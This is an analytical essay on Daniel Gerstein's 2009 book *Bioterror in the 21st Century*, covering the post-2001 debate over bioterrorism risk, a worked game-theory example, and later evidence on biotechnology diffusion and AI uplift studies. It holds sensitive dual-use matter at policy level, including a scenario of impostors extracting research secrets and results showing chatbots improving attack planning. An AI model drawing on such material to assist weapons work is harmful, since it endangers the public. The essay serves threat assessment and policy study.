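# Daniel Gerstein's "Bioterror in the 21st Century" (2009) and Its Threat Assessment

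## The book, its author and the bioterrorism debate of 2009

Daniel Gerstein's *Bioterror in the 21st Century: Emerging Threats in a New Global Environment* is a 256-page study of bioterrorism, the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or toxin by a non-state group or individual to kill, sicken or frighten people. The Naval Institute Press of Annapolis, Maryland, published it in October 2009. The book offers a threat assessment, meaning a judgement of who might attack, with what ability and intention, and how likely and harmful the attack would be. A bookseller lists its audience as professional and scholarly. The reviewer for Air University's *Strategic Studies Quarterly* thought it would serve people with little or no experience of the field, a group that includes many of the officials who set biodefense budgets.

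Biological agents are disease-causing microbes, chiefly bacteria and viruses, and the toxins that living things produce. Smallpox and plague are contagious, so each victim can infect others, whereas anthrax endangers only people who come into direct contact with the spores. Much of the knowledge and equipment involved is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and hostile uses. For example, a fermenter used to make vaccines looks much like one used to make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no verification system.

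### The author

Gerstein came to bioterrorism through the Army, and his background suits his later treatment of it as a problem in game theory. His curriculum vitae, on file with the U.S. House of Representatives, lists an engineering degree from West Point, a master's in operations research (the mathematical study of decisions and the use of resources) from Georgia Tech, and a doctorate in biodefense from George Mason University. In the late 1980s he worked as an analyst at the Army Concepts Analysis Agency, which named him the best of its 250 analysts in 1987. He later commanded signals units in Germany, Bosnia and the United States.

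From 2006 to 2009 Gerstein was vice president for homeland security services at L-3 Communications, a defence contractor. His unit sold port security, emergency response, exercises and preparedness against weapons of mass destruction (WMD) to American and foreign customers. In the years before the book came out, he therefore earned his living from a market that fear of such weapons had helped to create. That does not make his argument wrong, but sceptics at the time counted contractors among the interests that sustained the alarm about bioterrorism.

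Gerstein moved to the Pentagon in 2009. Until 2011 he was principal director for countering weapons of mass destruction and handled the department's positions on several treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention. He then spent three years at the Department of Homeland Security as deputy and acting under secretary for science and technology, with a budget of more than $1 billion a year. He joined RAND, a policy research organisation, in December 2014. The Federation of American Scientists lists him as its board secretary and as a senior policy researcher at RAND.

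### The anthrax letters and the money that followed

About a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing dried anthrax spores to three television networks, the *New York Post* and a tabloid publisher in Florida. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at the Florida company, died on 5 October. Two more letters, containing a more refined powder, then went to the offices of Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Spores leaked from letters in the post, infecting postal workers and contaminating other people's mail. *World at Risk* (2008), the report of the WMD Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress had set up, reports that 22 people had contracted anthrax by November, half through the skin and half through the lungs. Five of the eleven who inhaled spores died.

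The response was poor. Two assistants to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw fell ill after handling a letter, and health officials, including experts at the Army's biodefense centre, three times blamed a spider bite. Nearly three weeks passed before anyone made the right diagnosis. Leonard Cole, a professor at Rutgers University, estimated the economic cost of the letters at more than $6 billion.

In August 2008 the government named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. Ivins was a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory who had worked with anthrax for about twenty years. He had killed himself shortly before prosecutors were to indict him, so he was never tried. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, four months after Gerstein's book appeared, concluding that Ivins had acted alone. By then its investigators had conducted more than 10,000 witness interviews.

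Washington had meanwhile spent heavily, though estimates of the total varied with the source and with what was counted. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, gave a figure of about $50 billion since 2001. Milton Leitenberg, a long-standing scholar of biological weapons, wrote in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* in March 2009 that the government had authorized $57 billion, and soon afterwards raised his total to $64 billion appropriated. Michael Moodie, a former arms control official, reviewed a sceptical book by the immunologist William Clark that year for *Issues in Science and Technology*. His review, *The Bioterror Threat*, noted that other estimates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than Clark's rough $50 billion. No one disputed that this was a lot of money to spend on a danger that had so far killed five Americans. The debate was over whether those deaths were a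 warning of worse to come or a fair measure of the threat.

### A forecast with a deadline

Moodie gave the two sides of this argument loaded labels, "hypers" and "calibrators", and plainly preferred the calibrators. The most prominent statement of alarm came from the WMD Commission, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. After six months and more than 250 interviews, its nine members announced in December 2008 that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Graham and Talent included nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons in this category in their joint statement to the Senate (2008). They thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one because dual-use materials, equipment and know-how were spreading so fast.

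The commission's view of the present threat was less alarming than its headline suggests. It accepted that no terrorist group could then carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, and it warned against exaggerating the danger, because even Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, had failed to do so. But the members worried that this might change quickly if a group recruited the right expert. They wrote that the real concern was "that biologists will become terrorists". Their obvious example was the anthrax case, in which the suspect was a government scientist.

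The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected that in over 100 pages the commission never explained how it had arrived at its forecast of "more likely than not", beyond having talked to many experts. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, told the Arms Control Association for its report *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the forecast rested on a government estimate under which a single letter bomb killing "one or several people" could count as the attack. If so, the public heard a prediction of catastrophe while the underlying estimate allowed for something much smaller. Graham replied that the 2001 letters had killed only five people and still cost billions. Despite Sokolski's objection, the WMD Commission (2010) described the forecast a little over a year later as a unanimous assessment.

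After the deadline passed, Al Mauroni, director of the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, reported in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (2014) that he had found no terrorist WMD incident anywhere in the world, setting aside the FBI's very broad definition of such weapons. The biological cases were hoaxes with harmless white powder and a few abortive attempts to use ricin, a plant toxin. Terrorists seem to have been unable to meet even the low bar Sokolski had set.

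The absence of an attack counts against the commission less than it might appear to, because an event with a probability just over one half fails to happen nearly half the time. Suppose someone in 2008 had given equal credit to the commission, at 50 per cent, and to a sceptic who put the chance at 5 per cent. Five years without an attack should have moved that person to favour the sceptic by about two to one, a real but modest shift. The commission's forecast was also conditional on the world failing to act, so a defender can always say that the world did act. Mauroni doubted that sound policy deserved the credit. He allowed that the campaign against al-Qaeda might have disrupted plans, but thought that terrorist groups might equally have lacked the interest or the ability all along. The absence of attacks cannot by itself separate these explanations.

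### Leitenberg's case against the alarm

Leitenberg's *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* opens by comparing deaths from infections with deaths from bioterrorism. About 1.7 million patients a year get infections in American hospitals, and about 99,000 of them die. The bacterium *Clostridium difficile* alone causes 15,000 to 20,000 deaths a year. Bioterrorism killed no Americans in the twentieth century and five in the first years of the twenty-first. Compared with the $64 billion, these numbers are a strong argument about public health priorities. They are a weaker argument about the danger of bioterrorism, because annual death counts don't reflect the risk of a rare catastrophe before it happens.

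Leitenberg's better evidence is the record of past attempts. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, sickened 751 people with salmonella but failed to swing a local election. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons from 1990 to 1993 and never obtained a strain that could cause disease. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project had barely begun when allied forces overran it in December 2001, and it too lacked a usable strain. Leitenberg found no evidence that any state had ever helped terrorists with such weapons. He also noted that official estimates of the number of states with offensive programmes had fallen from thirteen in 2001 to about half a dozen. The one technically accomplished attack came from a trained insider with free access to a government laboratory, and he thought this fundamentally changed the assessment of where the risk lay.

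Leitenberg and the commission both thought that bioterrorism was difficult because it required skill, and that Ivins had that skill. The commission inferred that a terrorist group could hire someone like him, while Leitenberg inferred that the government should look harder at its own laboratories, where the post-2001 money had greatly enlarged the workforce. Before 2001, perhaps several hundred American scientists handled the most dangerous agents; by August 2008, 14,797 were authorized to do so. If insiders are the most likely attackers, a programme that trains thousands more of them increases the risk of an attack.

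Leitenberg also objected that officials kept presenting vulnerability assessments, which estimate what would happen if someone released a given agent in a given city, as threat assessments. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 agents by multiplying the estimated likelihood of an attack by its projected consequences. The likelihoods came partly from experts' subjective judgements, and Leitenberg suspected that little or no intelligence supported them, since hardly any group was running a programme that could be observed. When a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended modelling an "intelligent" and "adaptive" adversary, he answered that this would credit terrorists with abilities none of them had. The objection also applies to Gerstein, because classical game theory assumes an opponent who chooses well.

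Leitenberg claimed that the warnings themselves created the danger. He cited a message of April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly calling them easy to make. The message supports Leitenberg's account of where the idea came from, but it is also evidence that a capable terrorist organisation, once interested, tried to act on the idea.

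### Danzig's middle position

In December 2009, two months after Gerstein's book, Danzig published *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*. He conceded much to the sceptics. He thought terrorists are risk-averse and imitative, so most will stay with explosives, which they know. Only groups with money, patience and somewhere safe to work had started biological programmes. He wrote that "no sound calculation" could determine whether an attack would come within the next decade, year or month.

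Danzig did not think this justified complacency. He called al-Qaeda a threat, by which he meant a particular enemy that could be defeated. He considered the means of biological attack a risk that would outlast al-Qaeda, because any future group or individual with a grievance could use them. He gave the example of the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who sent bombs for 18 years before his capture, and suggested that a similar attacker might have a doctorate in biology. One successful attack could also inspire imitators, as had happened with aircraft hijacking. Danzig concluded that the turn to bioterrorism "seems more likely than not".

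Those are nearly the commission's words, without the date. Omitting the date was more honest about what anyone could know, but it also means that no number of years without an attack can prove Danzig wrong. Leitenberg was counting existing enemies, whose track record provides little evidence about the future enemies Danzig was worried about.

They also disagreed widely about consequences. In October 2009 the commission cited an intelligence study's estimate that a small airborne release of anthrax could kill over 450,000 Americans, more than died in the Second World War. Danzig expected tens of thousands of deaths from an efficient attack of roughly that size. Leitenberg thought hundreds of deaths more likely, and doubted that any known terrorist group could make the material. Because informed estimates of the same event differed by a factor of a thousand, multiplying likelihood by harm could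 not determine how much to spend.

### Where Gerstein stood

The publisher's description of *Bioterror in the 21st Century* places the book between those who thought an "Armageddon-like attack" imminent and those who thought the threat exaggerated, and says fact and fiction had become hard to tell apart in the debate. It promises an objective approach based on game theory. But the description leans somewhat toward the first group, calling bioterrorism "a very real threat to humankind" and saying that the three forces behind it, globalization, terrorism and biotechnology, are all growing exponentially. Leitenberg traced part of that thesis, the idea that advancing biology and the global spread of technology heighten the danger, to Douglas Feith, a Reagan-era defence official who put it forward in 1986. Leitenberg replied that after more than twenty years of both, there were fewer state programmes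 and hardly any terrorist ones. Moodie thought the weak point of Clark's sceptical book was that it said almost nothing about where the science was going.

According to the publisher, Gerstein was concerned less with predicting behaviour than with understanding how "more and more dangerous capabilities" spread around the world. If that is a fair account of the book, a better test of it than the absence of an attack by the end of 2013 is whether those capabilities have spread to people who would use them.

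## Gerstein's argument and how reviewers judged it

Gerstein builds his argument around what he calls a nexus of globalization, terrorism and biotechnology. Harold Laurence of the Army Command and General Staff College gives the fullest account of the argument in his review for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Gary Anderson, a retired Marine Corps officer who reviewed the book for the *Washington Times* in January 2010, adds the history and some of the scenarios.

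### Globalization, terrorism and biotechnology

According to Laurence, Gerstein thinks globalization matters because people travel and mix quickly, which helps contagious diseases spread, and because anyone with an internet connection can find a troubling amount of information about dangerous biology. Anderson illustrated the travel point with the man who had just tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. If the man had carried a deadly infection instead of a bomb, Anderson wrote, his fellow passengers would probably have spread it across the United States and Canada. This assumes the disease spreads easily between people before anyone notices it. Faster travel adds very little to the danger from anthrax, which is not contagious.

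Gerstein argues that major terrorist attacks have tended to become deadlier over time and, according to Laurence, implies that this will continue. September 11 dominates any such trend, and no attack in the following eight years came close to its toll. The hijackers also killed nearly 3,000 people without any exotic weapon. The trend is therefore decent evidence that some groups want to kill on a large scale, but poor evidence that they will use disease to do it. Anderson reports that, as evidence of al-Qaeda's interest, Gerstein cites an autobiography by one of Osama bin Laden's sons, who recalled the children's anguish when their pets were used in biological weapons experiments. Experiments on pets suggest that al-Qaeda was interested in such weapons but did not have much ability to make them.

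According to Laurence, Gerstein's main message about biotechnology is that it is advancing faster than anyone can control it. The same discoveries that heal people could help someone harm them. A well-meaning researcher might create and release a dangerous pathogen by mistake, and each new laboratory that studies such organisms makes an accident or a theft more likely. Gerstein believed in the bioterrorism threat and Leitenberg was one of its leading sceptics, but both considered biodefence work itself a source of danger. The game theory that Gerstein goes on to use does not cover accidents, because they involve no attacker.

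Gerstein's claim is about the combination of a wish to kill many people, the means to make a weapon and a way of reaching the victims. A bioterrorist needs all three, so growth in two of them matters little if the third is missing. A sceptic could therefore accept nearly everything Gerstein wrote about globalization and biotechnology and still think the risk low.

### Why armies rarely used biological weapons

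Armies have seldom used disease in conventional war. According to Anderson's summary, Gerstein argues that this is because disease made a poor weapon. Biological agents were hard to aim and usually slow to take effect. A contagious disease could infect the attacker's own troops, and a noncontagious one had limited strategic value.

Gerstein thought much of this could change. Nanotechnology, which means engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, might make biological weapons more selective, and globalization would make distributing them easier and faster. Many of the emerging agents also have peaceful uses. According to Anderson, Gerstein concludes that terrorists would find such weapons much more attractive than states would.

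The nanotechnology argument doesn't support that conclusion very well. Selective weapons would help an army, which has troops to protect, but a group that doesn't care whom it kills has little use for them. The history supports the conclusion better. Slow action and uncontrolled spread put generals off, but they matter much less to someone who wants to cause fear and has no front line to hold.

Anderson ranks chemical weapons as the easiest for terrorists to use and nuclear weapons as the hardest. He stresses that biological weapons are only "somewhat" easier to produce than nuclear ones, and writes that effective biological warfare is extremely difficult, "as Mr. Gerstein points out". So in 2009 Gerstein agreed with Leitenberg and the WMD Commission about the difficulty, but like the commission, he expected it to decrease.

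One of his scenarios describes how terrorists might get around this obstacle by posing as fellow scientists and tricking biotechnology researchers into revealing secrets from peaceful work, which speeds up the development of a very serious weapon. The commission feared that a group would recruit an expert, and Leitenberg that an expert would act alone, but in this scenario the experts don't know they are helping. The weak point is the disguise. Conversation can convey facts, but much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and from colleagues. An impostor who worked beside real scientists for months might pick some of it up, but anyone able to pass as a colleague for that long would already have much of the training the group was trying to steal.

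### Groups and payoffs

Gerstein decides where defenders should spend by using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Laurence compares this to how military planners identify an enemy's most likely course of action and plan against it.

Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) were already pressing the government to do something similar in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They spoke for the committee whose advice on modelling an intelligent adversary Leitenberg had rejected. They complained that the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 ranking of agents treated terrorists much like earthquakes, multiplying a small probability for each step in an attack. They argued that the same method would have made the risk of an attack on the World Trade Center with aircraft look insignificant before September 2001. Al-Qaeda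 looked for the best plan it could carry out rather than choosing one at random. They therefore wanted models in which analysts enter the terrorists' objectives and the model predicts the likely attack. One of their three suggestions was a game-theoretic model.

Gerstein sorts terrorist groups into traditional, waning and apocalyptic. Raymond Franck and Francois Melese had already sorted them by motive, into political and fanatic groups, in a 2004 article that the blog post *Exploring The Structure Of Terrorist WMD Decisions* (2009) summarizes. Both want to damage a government and influence an audience, but fanatic groups are more likely to treat the damage as the main objective, and so are more drawn to weapons of mass destruction.

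For each type of group, Gerstein draws up payoff tables, which list what the attacker and the defender gain or lose under each combination of choices. He then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. According to Laurence, Gerstein finds a likely equilibrium for traditional groups and suggests allocating resources based on it. He largely sets waning groups aside because they are in decline. He finds that apocalyptic groups have no Nash equilibrium, which leaves, in Laurence's words, "little evidence to make recommendations regarding their actions".

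This failure of the method matters because apocalyptic groups have the least reason to fear an uncontrolled epidemic. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek later reached a compatible judgement about COVID-19. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editor*, they found that the pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults to turn to biological weapons but would more likely discourage most other groups. They also said it might encourage some radical environmentalists, some extreme right-wing groups and some Islamist extremists, so Gerstein's three types may be too broad to identify the groups that matter.

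### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not Gerstein's. An apocalyptic group chooses between a conventional and a biological attack. The government chooses between general protection, such as police work and guards, and biodefence, such as vaccines and detectors. Each cell lists the group's payoff first and the government's second.

| | General protection | Biodefence |
|---|---|---|
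| Conventional attack | 3, −3 | 4, −5 |
| Biological attack | 10, −10 | 2, −4 |

If the group chooses a conventional attack and the government chooses general protection, the group gains by switching to a biological attack, which raises its payoff from 3 to 10. The government then gains by switching to biodefence, which cuts its loss from 10 to 4. Against biodefence, the group does better with a conventional attack, which raises its payoff from 2 to 4. The government then prefers general protection again. This returns both sides to their original choices, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

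A traditional group has supporters it does not want to horrify. If a biological attack is worth only 2 to this group against general protection and 0 against biodefence, with the other numbers unchanged, the group prefers a conventional attack whatever the government does. The government's best reply is general protection, and neither side would gain by changing its choice.

So far this matches the pattern Laurence describes, but the apocalyptic game does have an equilibrium. John Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one, if players may choose at random with set probabilities. In less than a page, he took the set of best replies to each combination of strategies and used a fixed-point theorem to show that at least one combination must be a best reply to itself.

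In equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. If the government chooses biodefence with probability *q*, a conventional attack is worth 3 + *q* to the group on average and a biological attack is worth 10 − 8*q*. These are equal when *q* is 7/9. If the group attacks biologically with probability *p*, the government loses 3 + 7*p* on average with general protection and 5 − *p* with biodefence. These are equal when *p* is 1/4. The group therefore chooses a biological attack a quarter of the time, and the government chooses biodefence seven-ninths of the time and loses 4.75 on average.

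### What "no equilibrium" could mean

Given Nash's theorem, the result Laurence reports cannot be literally true of a finite table with definite payoffs. Gerstein most likely meant that apocalyptic groups have no equilibrium in fixed choices, but he or Laurence may have used "equilibrium" loosely. Laurence describes it as the point where "rewards and risks are balanced" between the two sides, which is not Nash's definition. A group that welcomes its own destruction may well have no such balance.

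Even the narrower claim does not hold for all apocalyptic groups. Suppose the group in the example valued a biological attack against biodefence at 5 instead of 2. It would then attack biologically whatever the government did, the government would choose biodefence, and the outcome would be stable. A single-minded group is therefore easier to predict than one that weighs its options. The equilibrium in fixed choices disappears only if good defences would deter the group, which is a fairly optimistic assumption about an apocalyptic group.

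If that assumption holds, the table does yield advice about apocalyptic groups. Attackers can often see a government's defences before they choose. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (2019) models such a case, in which the defender first spreads protection over the targets by probability and the attacker observes this before picking a target. In the example, if the government visibly commits to biodefence slightly more than seven-ninths of the time, the group always does best with a conventional attack, and the government's average loss falls from 4.75 to about 4.56. Laurence reports that Gerstein's final chapter suggests the best defence besides physical protection may be to convince potential bioterrorists that an attack is not in their interest. The example supports this for apocalyptic groups, about which Gerstein apparently had little to recommend.

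Random choice suits some defences better than others. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) cites work on randomized patrols for fare inspection, where an inspector can easily board a different train each day. Planners cannot maintain a vaccine stockpile on only seven days out of nine. They could instead treat 7/9 as a share of the budget, but only if part of the money buys a proportionate part of the protection.

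Gerstein's advice about traditional groups has a more serious problem, because a government does not know in advance which type of group will attack. If his equilibrium resembled the one above, planning around it means choosing general protection, which gives an apocalyptic group its payoff of 10. With the numbers in the table, general protection is still the best choice as long as fewer than one attacker in four is apocalyptic. If the government's loss from an undefended biological attack rises from 10 to 100, the threshold drops to one in 49. The right policy therefore depends on how many apocalyptic groups exist and how much harm they could do. Game theory can't settle either question, and Leitenberg, Danzig and the commission disagreed about both.

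### The reviews

Laurence called the use of game theory valuable and expected it to help policymakers allocate limited resources. He complained that the book is "relatively generic" and its conclusions broad, which he attributed to the need to keep the material unclassified. He also thought the book already felt out of date, though he blamed the pace of biotechnology rather than Gerstein.

Laurence was generous. Secrecy can explain why a book leaves out intelligence about particular groups, but an unclassified analysis can still be specific. *Smallpox, risks of terrorist attacks, and the Nash equilibrium* applies game theory to a single decision: whether to vaccinate healthcare workers before a smallpox attack or wait until after one, when the terrorist may be planning either a real attack or a hoax. A health department could do much more with an answer to that question than with an equilibrium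 for traditional terrorist groups in general.

Anderson objected to the method itself. He thought game theory pushes people to quantify the tools they already have, when they need critical and creative ideas about deterring attacks and limiting the damage. He would have preferred a range of approaches that included red-team war games, in which people play the enemy and look for ways to win. He teaches a course in red teaming, so the preference is not surprising, but the worked example supports his objection to relying on numbers. Changing one payoff moved the threshold from one attacker in four to one in 49, and no one knows the true payoff. The scenario of the deceived researchers also supports him, because someone had to think of it by imagining how an enemy might behave, and a payoff table would not have produced it.

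Sandler and Siqueira (2008) defend the method, calling game theory an appropriate tool for capturing the interactions between terrorists and governments. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021), a review of the field, credits it with taking account of how terrorists respond to new defences, which a list of fixed probabilities cannot do. Red teams can also do this, but clever players usually find some way through, so the exercises are better at revealing vulnerabilities than at estimating what anyone is likely to try. Leitenberg had made much the same complaint about official threat assessments.

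Planners can use both. A red team could suggest which options belong in the table, and game theory could then help work out which of them an enemy would prefer. Parnell and colleagues had already recommended using several models together, and their game-theoretic model would have varied the consequences at random to reflect uncertainty that a single table of fixed payoffs doesn't show.

Anderson's smaller complaints were that the charts were hard to read and looked like slides from Gerstein's lectures, and that the policy recommendations were common sense and had mostly appeared in other reports. He still thought the book could serve as a text for a college course in arms control.

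The publisher's endorsements are warmer, as expected of quotations chosen to sell a book. James Gilmore, who had chaired a federal commission on homeland security, wrote that modern terrorists' determination made a biological attack "more possible than ever". Jim Lacey, the editor of a collection of jihadist writings, said that the country must heed the book to avert a calamity that could rival the Black Plague. C. L. Gilbert, a professor of medicine at George Washington University, called it timely because it appeared during the swine flu pandemic. Mauroni, who later reported finding no terrorist WMD incident by the end of 2013, called Gerstein's review of the threat "thoughtful and balanced" and his process for setting priorities sound. Lacey and Mauroni seem to have read the book quite differently, and Mauroni's reading is easier to reconcile with Gerstein's view that effective attacks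 are extremely difficult.

Few scholars appear to have engaged with the book. Searches found only two reviews, Laurence's and Anderson's, and no papers citing it in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. PubMed has limited coverage of security studies, so scholars in that field may have used the book in work that PubMed doesn't index. Still, there is little sign that anyone tested Gerstein's payoff tables or developed them further.

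The publisher defends the book as being more about how dangerous capabilities spread than about prediction. This is a fair answer to the charge of being out of date, since an account of that spread can outlast the particular discoveries it describes, but it is a poor answer to the complaint about generality, because the book's advice still relies on prediction. The publisher says that game theory can help in developing "mitigation strategies", and Gerstein, by Laurence's account, wants governments to allocate resources according to what a traditional group will probably do.

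## Whether wider access to biotechnology has made attacks easier

Gerstein continued to argue after 2009 that dangerous capabilities spread along with the technology. In 2016 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place that made gene editing faster and cheaper. Flagg (2016), in *CRISPR in International Affairs*, quotes his warning that policymakers must "seriously consider" whether advances in biotechnology had made the bioweapons treaty obsolete. Another article in the magazine, *How genetic editing became a national security threat*, covered dangers from accidental releases to biological attacks. In 2016 a company was already selling CRISPR kits to hobbyists for $140, and James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, had put genome editing on a list of weapons of mass destruction.

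Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy's 2024 RAND report, *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, assessed the risk of a synthetic pandemic, one started by an engineered virus. The Sociable, a website whose commentary on the report is conspiratorial, reproduces several of its main passages. In them, Gerstein and his co-authors predict that "more potential terrorist actors" will have access to synthetic biology over the next ten years, and note that high-school students now use techniques that were state of the art a decade earlier.

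They were less sure that an attacker with such access could cause a pandemic. An engineered virus might devastate the people it first reached and then fail to spread, because no one can be certain how it would evolve. They thought the risks would be similar to those of a natural pandemic, except for the very heavy doses near the point of release.

The prediction about access is plausible, but it leaves open how much people can do with what they have access to. A student who completes a standard exercise has a teacher and a kit designed to work. Many people nonetheless think biotechnology is undergoing deskilling, meaning that its techniques are coming to require less training and experience. Axios' *Top threats from weaponized organisms* (2018) reported that researchers had told the Defense Department that year that synthetic biology could already be weaponized in part. In Foreign Affairs'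 *The New Bioweapons* (2024), Brent, McKelvey and Matheny wrote that biotechnology, with help from AI, had made it "simpler than ever to produce diseases".

### What written instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study the history of weapons programmes, recalled similar warnings in *Gene drives* (2016). The artificial synthesis of poliovirus, and later some experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, had each prompted warnings that biological weapons would soon be easier, cheaper and faster to make. They think such warnings overlook the tacit knowledge and organization a weapons programme needs.

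Research on CRISPR gives some evidence that published instructions are not enough to make a technique work. Many laboratories order CRISPR materials, but few publish results with them, and those near the two leading American centres, in Berkeley and around Boston, succeed more often. If instructions were enough, location should matter much less. This evidence has weaknesses, since good scientists may choose to work near good centres, and someone who copies a routine edit has nothing new to publish.

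A case from cancer research is stronger evidence. Two laboratories could not get the same results from the same experiment, even after they had standardized their equipment and materials and discussed the problem by email and telephone. Scientists from both teams had to work side by side before they found that one laboratory stirred the cells gently and the other shook them vigorously. These were experts who wanted to help each other, whereas a novice working in secret from a published method would have no one to ask.

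Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel also point out that editing an organism is only one stage in making a weapon. A group must also produce the agent in quantity, keep it alive and deliver it, which takes management as well as science. Even with a state's resources, Soviet scientists who engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics found that the new strains were less able to cause disease.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but failed at an earlier stage, the choice of organism. Kathryn Ziden of the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, writes that the cult mistakenly used a harmless strain when it attempted an anthrax attack in Tokyo in 1993. This failure is a fair reason to doubt that a lone amateur would do better, although better access to materials or advice might have prevented the mistake. It is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of competent organisation than for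 the importance of manual laboratory skill.

Jia, Bostock and Mak replied directly to the tacit-knowledge argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026 by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They also claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. They cite the 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms.

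Nearly all of those people had teachers, colleagues and working laboratories, which is how people normally acquire tacit knowledge. The figures therefore don't show that a novice could manage alone. The large number of people who now have training may matter more for a threat assessment, because the government's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a trained scientist.

### The book's expectations against events

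Reviewers and the publisher attribute several expectations to *Bioterror in the 21st Century*, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

Biotechnology has spread, as expected. Hobbyists can buy gene-editing kits, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, which widens the range of people who can use specialist design tools. The publisher's claim of exponential growth is less certain. In the 2010s an executive at Gen9, a gene-synthesis company, complained that a bottleneck had kept the field from matching the exponential progress of DNA sequencing. In RAND's *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) offer a repeatable method for judging how far maturing technology helps someone develop a harmful agent. The method depends on expert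 opinion, and they recommend consulting a broader variety of experts.

Gerstein also expected terrorists to find the new weapons much more attractive than states would. Little that has happened since supports this. There is no public record of a mass-casualty bioterrorist attack since 2009. AI CERTs, a certification company, cites a RAND count of 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist incidents over fifty years, or about one in 5,800. A fifty-year total can't show whether the rate has changed since the book appeared, and failed or abandoned plans may never become public. Still, biological attacks have remained very rare while the tools have become much easier to get.

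Whether terrorist attacks have kept getting deadlier is harder to judge. No later attack has killed as many people as September 11. Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, well under half as many, and it used conventional weapons. This is evidence against a steady rise in the worst attacks, but it is little evidence about average deaths per attack, which depend heavily on which acts of war an analyst counts as terrorism.

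Gerstein's concern about laboratories has held up better. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) describes growing numbers of high-risk laboratories and more frequent dangerous incidents. A Hoover Institution paper calls laboratory accidents common and cites the case of Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a laboratory studying smallpox and in 1978 became the last person to die of the disease. The rise in incidents may reflect the larger number of laboratories rather than lower safety at each one, but it still means more chances for an accidental release, which is a danger even if no terrorist ever acquires a biological weapon.

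No publicly known case has borne out the forecast about nanotechnology. The best-known biological use of nanotechnology since 2009 has been defensive, in the tiny fat particles that carry the mRNA in some COVID-19 vaccines. A secret state programme might have gone further, but there is no sign that terrorists have gained more selective weapons. COVID-19 confirmed the simpler point that modern travel spreads a contagious disease quickly. It also showed that such a disease is hard to confine to particular people, which makes rapid spread less useful to terrorists who want to choose their victims.

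### What AI models add on paper

AI chatbots appeared long after the book, so evidence about them bears on Gerstein's general claim about spreading capability rather than on any forecast he made about AI. Researchers measure the chatbots' effect as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it.

In an early experiment that RAND published in 2024, participants planned a biological attack on paper, with or without a chatbot. Christopher Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. Users of one model scored slightly lower than people with only the internet, and users of another scored slightly higher. AI CERTs notes that the small sample and the models' safeguards limited the conclusions. The models were also much weaker than today's.

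By early 2025, AI models knew much more. The Virology Capabilities Test asks troubleshooting questions that arise in specialized laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas of expertise. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. This weakens one version of the tacit-knowledge argument, because models can put into words some of what experts know, even if nobody had written it down in a convenient place.

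Novices can use some of that knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without expertise eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, but they generally did worse than the models working alone.

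AI also helps people with more training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Assessors judged none of the plans fully viable.

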